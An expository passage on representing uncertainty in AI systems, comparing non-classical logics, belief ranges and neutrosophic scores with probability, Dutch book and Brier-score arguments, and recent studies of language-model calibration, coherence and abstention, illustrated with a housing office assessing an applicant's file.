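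Belief and plausibility are both 0.5 for the well-tested coin, while belief is 0 and plausibility is 1 for the untested coin. The horse race is also no longer a paradox, because "horse 4 will win", "an even-numbered horse will win" and "an even-numbered horse other than 4 will win" can all have the range 0 to 1.

But if two equally trusted documents disagree about Vera's age, each puts a weight of 0.5 on its own side, and the result looks like the tested coin:

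| Statement | Probability | Belnap's value | Belief to plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested coin will land heads | 0.5 | Neither | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| The untested coin will land heads | 0.5 | Neither | 0 to 1 |
| Vera is over 65 | 0.5 | Both | 0.5 to 0.5 |

Belnap's values distinguish the conflict from the two coins, but both coins get the same value because no source has said how either will land. Probability ranges distinguish the untested coin from the tested one, but they don't show where sources conflict.

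A Bayesian, who uses probabilities for degrees of belief and updates them on evidence, can distinguish the coins without ranges by assigning probabilities to each coin's possible biases. Suppose that every possible bias of the untested coin is equally likely. The probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5, but after one head it rises to 2/3. For the tested coin, one more head moves the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.5000005. Before these tosses, the forecasts for the two coins are the same, but the distributions over their biases show how much the Bayesian still has to learn about each.

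Defenders of ranges can answer that treating every bias as equally likely is an assumption too. It implies that an untested coin has a probability of exactly 1/11 of landing heads ten times in a row, which is a surprisingly definite forecast from someone who knows nothing about the coin. But if the office uses the widest range, allowing every possible starting assumption about the bias, the range will never narrow, because some of those assumptions barely change whatever the results of the tosses.

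A range from 0 to 1 also doesn't help someone decide whether to accept a bet. Dubois and Prade concede that spreading probability evenly may be more useful for making decisions than for representing knowledge.

### Neutrosophic scores and "hyper-truth"

Neutrosophic logic, which the mathematician Florentin Smarandache introduced in the 1990s, gives each statement separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. Each score runs from 0 to 1, so the three can sum to anything from 0 to 3. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) applied these scores to language models. They call a sum above 1 "hyper-truth" and argue that probability cannot express such states because probabilities must add up to 1.

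They gave five statements to four older OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. One prompt asked for three independent scores and explained that they need not add up to 1. A second asked for the probabilities of "true", "uncertain" and "false", which had to add up to 1. A third asked only for the probabilities of yes and no, from which the researchers calculated an indeterminacy score. Each model answered each prompt five times per statement, giving 300 responses in total.

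The table shows the average scores from the first prompt, with two of the statements shortened.

| Statement | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity | Responses with hyper-truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to save a life is both right and wrong | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 95% |
| It will rain in New York tomorrow | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.305 | 70% |
| John is 1.75 m tall, so he is tall | 0.562 | 0.345 | 0.242 | 60% |
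| The number of stars in the universe is even | 0.160 | 0.865 | 0.280 | 55% |
| This sentence is false | 0.120 | 0.865 | 0.370 | 50% |

Overall, 66% of the responses showed hyper-truth. Random scores would show it more often, about 83% of the time, because three random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1 in five cases out of six. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache wrongly put the random rate at 50%, and so see a systematic preference for hyper-truth in the responses. Their paper also cites a replication by Tony Mason with models from five other companies, which found a rate of 84%, almost exactly the random rate.

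The scores also did not separate ignorance from paradox, although doing so is one of the main reasons for using them. The sentence about the stars and the self-contradictory sentence received the same average indeterminacy, 0.865. With the probability prompt, however, "uncertain" averaged 0.482 for the stars and 0.900 for the paradox. There was only one sentence of each kind, so these results may not apply to ignorance or paradox in general.

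The softmax layer, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache partly blame, makes the probabilities of a model's possible next tokens add up to 1. It doesn't limit the numbers that a model can write in its answer, and the same models, with the same kind of layer, wrote the scores that added up to more than 1. The researchers say that hyper-truth is something the prompt allows a model to declare, not a quantity they have measured inside it.

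Probability can express these cases if one asks about several distinct claims. The scores for "true", "uncertain" and "false" must add up to 1 only because the second prompt makes them mutually exclusive. For the lie, one could give 0.9 to "it breaks a moral rule" and 0.95 to "it is the best thing to do". Their sum of 1.85 is consistent with the laws of probability because both claims can be true. These two numbers describe the dilemma better than high scores for truth and falsity, which don't identify what is in conflict.

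The same approach works for conflicting sources. An assistant that hasn't yet read Vera's file could give 0.8 to "a document puts her over 65" and 0.4 to "a document puts her at 65 or under". *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (2020) formalizes this idea by defining probabilities over Belnap's logic, and *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) covers belief functions as well. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache are right that a single split between true, uncertain and false loses information, but the loss comes from the question they asked rather than from probability.

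### A third signal inside language models

A model's written scores may reveal little about how it represents a statement internally. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) therefore trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to sort statements into "true", "false" and "neither".

The researchers used 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They built three datasets with about 22,700 statements in total, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They created "neither" statements by inventing names that no model could have learned, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

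The method trains one probe for each label and combines the three results. It uses every token in a statement, whereas most earlier probes used only the last one. It sorted statements more reliably than the older true-or-false probes, which often confidently labelled statements about the invented cities "true" or "false". It also worked better on subjects outside its training data. Asking the models directly was less reliable because they overused one label.

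The directions that the probes found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, as they would have been if falsehood were simply the opposite of truth inside a model. When the researchers shifted the models' activations along the "true" direction, the probability of the correct next words changed more than that of random words of the same length. So the models seem to use this direction when they generate text, though shifting along an older probe's direction had almost as large an effect.

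The third signal may reflect unfamiliar words rather than a third truth value, because every "neither" statement contains invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that they still need to check whether such statements represent unknown or ambiguous facts well. They also limited the study to simple English statements about two things, and to probes that find only linear patterns.

Even a real signal for "the model doesn't know" would not support any particular set of truth tables. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as too little support for both a statement and its negation, using two probability thresholds. If both thresholds were 0.8, any statement with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 would be "neither", so the label is compatible with ordinary probability. Truth tables make claims about compound statements, which the study left out. One could test them with examples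 such as these:

| Compound statement | Strong Kleene | Weak Kleene | Checking every completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staakess is in Marbate, and Paris is in Japan | false | neither | false |
| Staakess is in Marbate, or it is not | neither | neither | true |

A probe that labelled the first statement "false" and the second "true" would count against both sets of tables.

Strong Kleene, weak Kleene and Łukasiewicz's tables all give the negation of a third-valued statement the third value, and there is some evidence that people do the same. Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neither True nor False* with sentences about groups. If three of five patients improved, many people consider both "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve" neither true nor false. No information is missing, so this "neither" has a different cause from the one about invented cities.

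Seven open models were each given 100 such scenarios and had to choose between "true", "false" and "neither". They chose "neither" for 40% of the positive sentences but only 8% of the negated ones, and called 84% of the negated ones false. On average, they chose "neither" for both sentences in 5% of the scenarios, and no model exceeded 15%. They were almost perfect on "all the patients improved" and "not all the patients improved", so they had the facts right.

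Explaining the rule in the prompt had opposite effects on different models. Yi-1.5 went from answering "neither" for both sentences in 1% of scenarios to doing so in 56%. Llama 3.1 went from 2% to 0%, and called both sentences false in 99% of scenarios. Four of the seven models come from families that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also probed. A third signal in a model's activations therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will reason with a third value.

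### What repeated answers reveal

Asking a model the same question several times and reading the answers can also show why it is uncertain. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some of a model's answers named Robert Borden and said he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and said he took office in July. Both sets of answers were factually correct, and they differed because the question didn't specify a month, which a count of the answers wouldn't show.

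The method collects ten answers from a language model and measures how widely they vary. If the variation is large enough, a second model uses the answers to classify the cause as ambiguity in the question, a gap in the first model's knowledge, or both.

To check these diagnoses, the researchers rewrote the questions more clearly and asked them again. If the diagnoses were right, this should have reduced the spread most for the ambiguous questions. The table shows the reductions on AmbigQA, a set of questions with several valid answers, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

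| Diagnosis | AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 37% | 42% | 67% | 28% |
| Both | 28% | 32% | 54% | 24% |
| Missing knowledge | 24% | 30% | 52% | 24% |

The order is as expected in every column, but the differences are modest. On OpenBookQA, clarification halved Llama's spread even on questions where the diagnosis was missing knowledge. Either many of those diagnoses were wrong, or the clearer wording also helped the model recall facts. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows the true source of the uncertainty for each question.

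Nan and colleagues also had the second model name the missing fact, then added a web passage about it to the question. On difficult physics questions, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 30% to 72%, but Llama's only from 28% to 35%. They checked 40 physics and chemistry questions by hand and found that 23 still had wrong answers even with the added passage, mostly because of faulty logic or calculation. So some errors diagnosed as "missing knowledge" have other causes.

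The method also examines only questions on which the answers differ. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the spread is zero, so the question never reaches the second model.

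## Probability and calibration as the alternative

Supporters of probability apply two tests to a machine's degrees of belief. Calibration compares them with the facts, which is the only way to expose a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Coherence requires the numbers for related statements to fit together according to the laws of probability.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for coherence treats a degree of belief as a price. Someone who believes a statement to degree 0.5 should be willing to buy or sell, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing that a person whose beliefs break the laws of probability could lose money whatever happened, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved this in the 1930s.

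Suppose the housing office's assistant gives 0.5 to "Vera lives alone", 0.3 to "she lives with her husband" and 0.9 to "she lives alone or with her husband". The last figure should be 0.8, because the first two statements can't both be true. A bettor sells the assistant a ticket on the combined statement for 90p and buys tickets from it on the two separate statements for 50p and 30p.

| Vera lives | Assistant's balance after the sales | Wins on the combined ticket | Owes on the separate tickets | Result |
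|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | −10p | £1 | £1 | −10p |
| with her husband | −10p | £1 | £1 | −10p |
| with a lodger | −10p | 0 | 0 | −10p |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bettor can construct one against anyone whose prices break the laws of probability. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey those laws, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. A machine that applied fuzzy logic's minimum rule to the missing John Doe would pay 50p for a ticket on "he is alive and dead", which can never win.

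Critics answer that the assistant could refuse to bet. They add that a bettor could take the opposite side of every bet in the table, which would guarantee the assistant a profit of 10p. If a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability, a possible sure gain looks like a reason to break them. But Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and these objections don't refute that interpretation. The assistant values the same prospect at 80p in one form and 90p in another, which is a fault even if nobody exploits it.

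Coherence is a strict requirement when the logic is difficult, because it demands a probability of 1 for every logical truth, including a long formula that nobody has managed to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone with no idea whether such a formula is true might more reasonably believe it to degree 0.5.

### Cox's theorem and Halpern's counterexample

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive probability from common sense, without any bets. He represented each degree of belief by a single number and made two main assumptions:

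- The belief in "not A" depends only on the belief in A.
- The belief in "A and B" depends only on the belief in A and the belief in B given that A is true.

The second assumption is weaker than truth-functionality. The belief that John Doe is dead, given that he is alive, is 0, so the calculation can return 0 for "alive and dead".

Cox concluded that such beliefs must be probabilities, though possibly on a different scale. For example, an assistant that always reported the square of the probability would meet both assumptions, and taking square roots would recover the probabilities.

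However, the proof needs more than these two assumptions. Dubois and Prade described beliefs that satisfy both, with the minimum as the combining function, but can't be rescaled into probabilities. Cox's proof excludes this case because it requires a smooth function, and the minimum has a kink. Halpern (2011) showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* that smoothness isn't enough either.

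The counterexample has only 12 possible states, and it depends on the order of combination. To find the belief in a chain of three statements, one can combine the first two numbers and then bring in the third, or start with the last two. Multiplication gives the same result either way, but Halpern's function doesn't:

| Order for 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the first two | 3/5 and 5/11 give 3/11 | 3/11 and 11/19 give 3/19 |
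| Start with the last two | 5/11 and 11/19 give 5/19 | 3/5 and 5/19 give slightly less than 3/19 |

No change of scale can turn this function into multiplication. Yet the beliefs don't contradict each other, because with only 12 states these three numbers never occur together in a single chain. The belief in "not A" is still 1 minus the belief in A, and beliefs in mutually exclusive statements still add.

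Halpern lists several repairs in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. One is to assume that the order of combination never matters, along with a technical condition on "not". Cox had explicitly made the first assumption, which Halpern at first overlooked. Another is to assume that chains of beliefs come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of numbers. A finite set of statements can't satisfy this, but one can add irrelevant statements about the tosses of a fair coin to fill the gaps. Halpern considers all the repairs strong and arguably unnatural. The coin tosses seem the mildest to us, since anyone can imagine a coin next to Vera's file, but they commit the office to beliefs about events it never wanted to consider.

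Supporters of interval probabilities reject Cox's assumption that a single number can represent every state of belief. Cox also took classical logic for granted. *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* examines his logical assumptions and concludes that the theorem doesn't make probability the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

### The argument from accuracy

Another argument relies only on a measure of how far beliefs are from the truth. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

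Suppose an assistant gives 0.7 to A and 0.5 to "not A". Lowering both figures by 0.1 makes them add up to 1, and also improves the total score whether A is true or false:

| | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| A is false | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

Every incoherent set of numbers likewise scores worse than some coherent set, whatever the facts are. No other set scores better than a coherent one in every case.

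This result depends on the squaring. If we add up the plain differences instead, both pairs score 0.8 when A is true and 1.2 when it is false, so the incoherent pair is no worse. Supporters reply that plain differences reward exaggeration. Someone who believes A to degree 0.7 can expect the smallest plain difference by reporting 1, but the best Brier score by reporting 0.7. A score that rewards honest reports like this is called a proper scoring rule. Critics can object that "expect" already means a probability-weighted average, which is part of the dispute.

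### Betting on statements that are partly true

The tickets so far pay £1 or nothing, so they suit only statements that are true or false. In *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, Milne extends the scheme by letting a ticket pay in proportion to the degree of truth. If a man of 1.75 m is tall to degree 0.5, a £1 ticket on "he is tall" pays 50p.

In the earlier example, a witness saw a man who was either 1.75 m tall (probability 0.6) or 1.85 m tall (0.4), so "he is tall" is true to degree 0.5 or 1 respectively. Suppose an assistant prices a ticket on "he is tall" at 80p and an ordinary ticket on "he is 1.85 m" at 40p. A bettor sells the assistant the first ticket and buys half of the second for 20p.

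| Man's height | Assistant's balance after the sales | Wins on "he is tall" | Owes on "he is 1.85 m" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 m | −60p | 50p | 0 | −10p |
| 1.85 m | −60p | £1 | 50p | −10p |

Any price other than 70p for the bet on "he is tall" guarantees a loss for either the buyer or the seller. That price matches the sentence's expected degree of truth. The bets therefore give an argument for Nicholas Smith's formula, which equates degree of belief with expected degree of truth.

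Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, had already applied such bets to several non-classical logics, including intuitionistic and paraconsistent ones. Mundici (2007), in *Bookmaking over infinite-valued events*, applied them to Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic. Flaminio (2021) explains Mundici's result in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*: prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they belong to a "state", a function that gives every statement its expected degree of truth.

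Degrees of truth and probabilities can therefore be used together, provided that the averaging comes last, as it did for the unvisited house. But the betting argument doesn't establish which truth table is right. If the minimum rule makes "the blob is pink and red" half-true, the ticket pays 50p and nobody suffers a sure loss. Someone also has to settle the bets, so a ticket on "in poor repair" is worthless until people agree how true that is when there are 24 defects.

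A third truth value requires a similar decision about what a ticket pays. If Vera never had an earlier grant, a ticket on "her earlier grant has ended" might pay nothing, half or the full £1. Paying nothing fits Kleene's logic, which designates only T. The tickets on the statement and on its negation can then both lose, so their fair prices may add up to less than £1.

### Why calibration needs discrimination

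A coherent machine can still be wrong about nearly everything, so its probabilities also need to be checked against outcomes. Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants live alone, and the assistant estimates, for each of 100 applicants, the probability that they live alone.

| Stated probability | Applicants | Live alone | Score for each who does | Score for each who doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
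| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 9.6 |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated, since 54 is 90% of 60 and 16 is 40% of 40. Its average Brier score is 15 / 100 = 0.15.

A program that gives 0.7 for everyone is perfectly calibrated too, but it is useless for deciding whom to ring because it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher numbers to true statements than to false ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups answers with similar probabilities, takes the gap between the average probability and the share of true answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

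| Assistant's numbers | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.4 | 0% | 79% | 0.15 |
| Always 0.7 | 0% | 50% | 0.21 |
| 1 or 0, for the same two groups | 22% | 79% | 0.22 |

The Brier score reflects both qualities. Separating the two groups improves the score by 0.06 compared with always answering 0.7. Exaggerating the numbers to 1 and 0 then worsens it by 0.07, so the third assistant sorts applicants as well as the first but scores worse than the one that always answers 0.7.

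### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program can ask the model whether a statement is true and read off the probability of "yes". This takes only one run, but the number describes the next token and may not match how likely the statement is to be true. In open questions, different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. If "Borden" gets 0.4 and "Robert Borden" gets 0.35, neither figure is the model's probability for that answer.

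The program can instead prompt the model for a confidence level, which works with any chatbot but can give poor results, especially with small models. Or it can collect several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree. This requires extra runs, and the measure of agreement isn't yet a probability.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, combined these methods with training. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in three stages:

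1. The model answers each training question several times. A program turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates an entropy, which is 0 if all the answers mean the same and rises as they spread out.
2. A formula called Platt scaling converts each entropy score s into a probability of error, 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B)). The researchers choose A and B to fit a separate set of questions with known answers.
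3. The model sees a question and its own answer, reasons about its uncertainty and states a probability of error. Reinforcement learning rewards it for coming close to the probability from the second stage.

After training, the model can state its uncertainty without producing many answers. For comparison, Jenane and colleagues trained another copy with a reward of 1 minus the Brier score, using only whether each answer was right or wrong. They tested all versions on general-knowledge questions like those in training, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the training didn't cover.

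| Version | Calibration error, general knowledge | AUROC, general knowledge | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.99% | 51.89% | 32.22% | 53.79% |
| Untrained, reasons first | 34.17% | 66.18% | 22.25% | 62.17% |
| Trained with the Brier score | 15.70% | 83.36% | 33.28% | 66.89% |
| Trained with entropy | 7.2% | 81.53% | 3.15% | 66.73% |

The untrained model's stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both kinds of training greatly improved this on questions like those used in training. On maths, the Brier-trained version was slightly worse calibrated than the untrained model, even though it had been trained with a proper scoring rule, which rewards calibrated confidence. The reward covered only the training questions, so nothing ensured that the model would be calibrated on others.

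The entropy-trained version was well calibrated on maths too, but its AUROC of about 67% is modest. The office would still miss many errors if it used this version to decide which answers to check. The experiment also covers only one model and one unfamiliar subject.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Rewarding a model for each answer separately doesn't ensure that its answers agree with one another. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested this by acting as the bettor against 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns, scaled by their usual variation, and asked in separate sessions how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges.

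One particularly incoherent set of answers assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add to 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes a profit of 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which also gives the size of the correction the answers need. If the profit is 0.01, moving each probability by at most one percentage point is enough to make the whole set coherent. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, which corresponds to corrections of about 0.2 and 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216,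 but the more coherent ones were usually more accurate.

In further tests of GPT-OSS-120B, adding questions about pairs of stocks, of the form "A and B", made its answers less coherent, raising the profit by 0.0024 on average. Some irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", also raised the profit. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Asking all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, so the model could make its answers consistent when the questions appeared together.

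Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a different law on seven newer models. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a neighbour is careful, 0.9 that the neighbour's report about Vera is true if the neighbour is careful, and 0.5 that it is true if not. Its direct answer for the report should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each number in a separate call and compared the direct answer with the calculated one.

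The table gives the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate instability from real inconsistency, and estimated how much of the gap remained.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
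| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average. It does for DeepSeek, which was nearly exact on most questions and far off on a few. For Claude Opus, Grok and GLM, the persistent gap may be zero, given the margin of error. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps.

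Nearly all the models passed the simplest check, that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. They also did well when the prompt supplied every number and left only a calculation. The hardest questions gave verbal evidence about claims that were true only if all of their several linked parts were true. The average gap on these questions was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku. A gap of 0.80 is about 19 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. On these claims, Haiku tended to rate the whole claim too high compared with its own figures for the parts, and Gemini too low, so the models had no common bias in judging "and".

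The best models are close to coherent, and others fall well short. A large gap is also a useful warning, because in every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was at most 0.1. This is partly because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The office could run this check on Vera's file without knowing the right answer.

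### Unfamiliar questions and questions without answers

A model's calibration is always relative to some set of questions, as the Brier-trained model's results on maths show. Confidence expressed in words has the same weakness. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied how 13 models use phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" on 11 datasets. They required the models only to use these phrases consistently, not to use them as people do.

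For each phrase, they took the sentences containing it and measured how often the model's other answers to the same question didn't contradict them. They took the average as the phrase's meaning for that model on that dataset. These meanings predicted the model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. So if the office learns from trivia questions how confident a model is when it writes "probably", that knowledge may not carry over to medical questions.

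The models seemed to rank the phrases in a similar order across datasets partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. Excluding this category lowered the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some claims never have an outcome to check a probability against. Nobody will find out whether the number of stars in the universe is even, and no later event will show whether a house with 20 defects was "really" in poor repair. For the house, the office can use Elkan's reading and check the probability against a vote of its inspectors. For the stars, only coherence can be checked. Andrews and Sarkar measured coherence before any outcome was known, by asking about stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. The average guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008. But they also point out that someone certain that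 every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### What people make of "85% confident"

A calibrated number helps only if its readers understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and showed them designs for confidence indicators, including one that read "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

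In the main experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, either right or wrong, to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw no indicator. Others saw source icons, a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, or sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

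Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. Showing low instead of high confidence therefore had only a small effect, but people were no better at detecting the errors themselves, which included a starting dose five times too high.

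The type of indicator no longer affected trust once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is unsurprising, because a confidence indicator adds little when the reader already knows whether the answer is right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after right answers and fell by an average of 1.42 after wrong ones, and Warren and colleagues found that it fell especially sharply after confident errors.

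Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, percentages produced the lowest initial trust of all the indicators, though the differences were small. Lower trust may have been appropriate, because many participants were looking at a wrong answer. The experiment measured opinions about a single screenshot, so it can't show whether people who use a well-calibrated system every day would learn to rely on its numbers.

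Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Respondents most often checked answers by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. The researchers recommend explaining what a confidence score represents and what it is based on. For Vera's file, "about 85 of 100 applicants with similar letters live alone" would be harder to misread than "85% confident".

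## Is "I don't know" a truth value or a decision?

Suppose the housing office's assistant gives a well-calibrated probability of 0.6 to "Vera lives alone". It can answer "yes", or say "I don't know" and pass her form to a member of staff. On this reading, "I don't know" is an action the assistant can take, and whether it is the right one depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### When answering pays

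Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstention (declining to answer) earns 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is better than abstaining only if p is greater than k / (1 + k).

| Loss for a wrong answer (k) | Answer if p is above | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
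| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | abstain |

The office might set k at 1 for sorting letters into piles and at 3 for approving payments. With the same belief about Vera, the assistant would answer in the first task and abstain in the second. Her household is the same in both, so the truth of the statement hasn't changed. The assistant says "I don't know" in the second task because the stakes are higher, and a truth value shouldn't depend on the stakes.

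A defender of Kleene's tables can reply that "unknown" doesn't depend on the stakes either, because the box on Vera's form is blank whatever the office plans to do. But that "unknown" describes the file. The office still needs a rule for acting on it, just as SQL has one rule for handling "unknown" in queries and another for handling it in constraints.

Abstaining is rarely worth exactly 0. If making a phone call loses 0.2 points and always finds the right answer, calling scores 0.8. Answering straight away is then better only if p is above 1 − 0.2 / (1 + k), which is 0.8 for k = 0, 0.9 for k = 1 and 0.95 for k = 3. So when finding out loses few points, asking can be worthwhile even if mistakes carry no penalty.

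### The trade between coverage and errors

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. A higher cut-off usually means fewer mistakes but also lower coverage.

Suppose the assistant reads 100 letters to find the year each tenancy began. Its calibrated probability of being right is 0.95 for 40 letters, 0.8 for 30, 0.6 for 20 and 0.4 for 10.

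| Cut-off | Answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 78 | 22 | 22% | 78 | 56 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 74 | 16 | 18% | 74 | 58 | 26 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 62 | 8 | 11% | 62 | 54 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Each value of k scores best at the cut-off given by the formula. A cut-off of 0.9 produces the fewest mistakes, but it loses too many right answers, even with k = 3.

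Selective prediction depends on discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. If the assistant gave 0.78 for every letter, any cut-off would either keep all 22 mistakes or discard all 78 right answers. The confidence values also need to be calibrated. If the assistant claimed 0.8 for the letters it gets right 60% of the time, it would answer them at a cut-off of 0.75, and its score for k = 3 would fall from 38 to 26.

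A tester may not know which value of k a user will need. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, deals with this in its Decision Index, which covers models that choose from a fixed set of options and give each option a probability. The score is 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where p is the probability the model gave its chosen option, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When p is 0.9, a right answer scores 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5. When p is 0.6, the scores are 92 and 32.

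The company describes this score as the reward for answering when the model's probability is above a threshold and sending the question elsewhere when it is below, averaged over every threshold. Its formula follows if a right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t, so that answering is worthwhile only if p is above t. Averaged over all t from 0 to 1, a right answer earns p − p²/2 and a wrong one loses p²/2. Multiplying these by 100 and adding 50 gives the company's formula. Its squared term is the Brier score, which therefore measures how useful a model's probabilities are for deciding when to abstain.

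### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set k to 0, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can only help. Guessing a stranger's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. With k = 1, it would lose about 0.99 points on average. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

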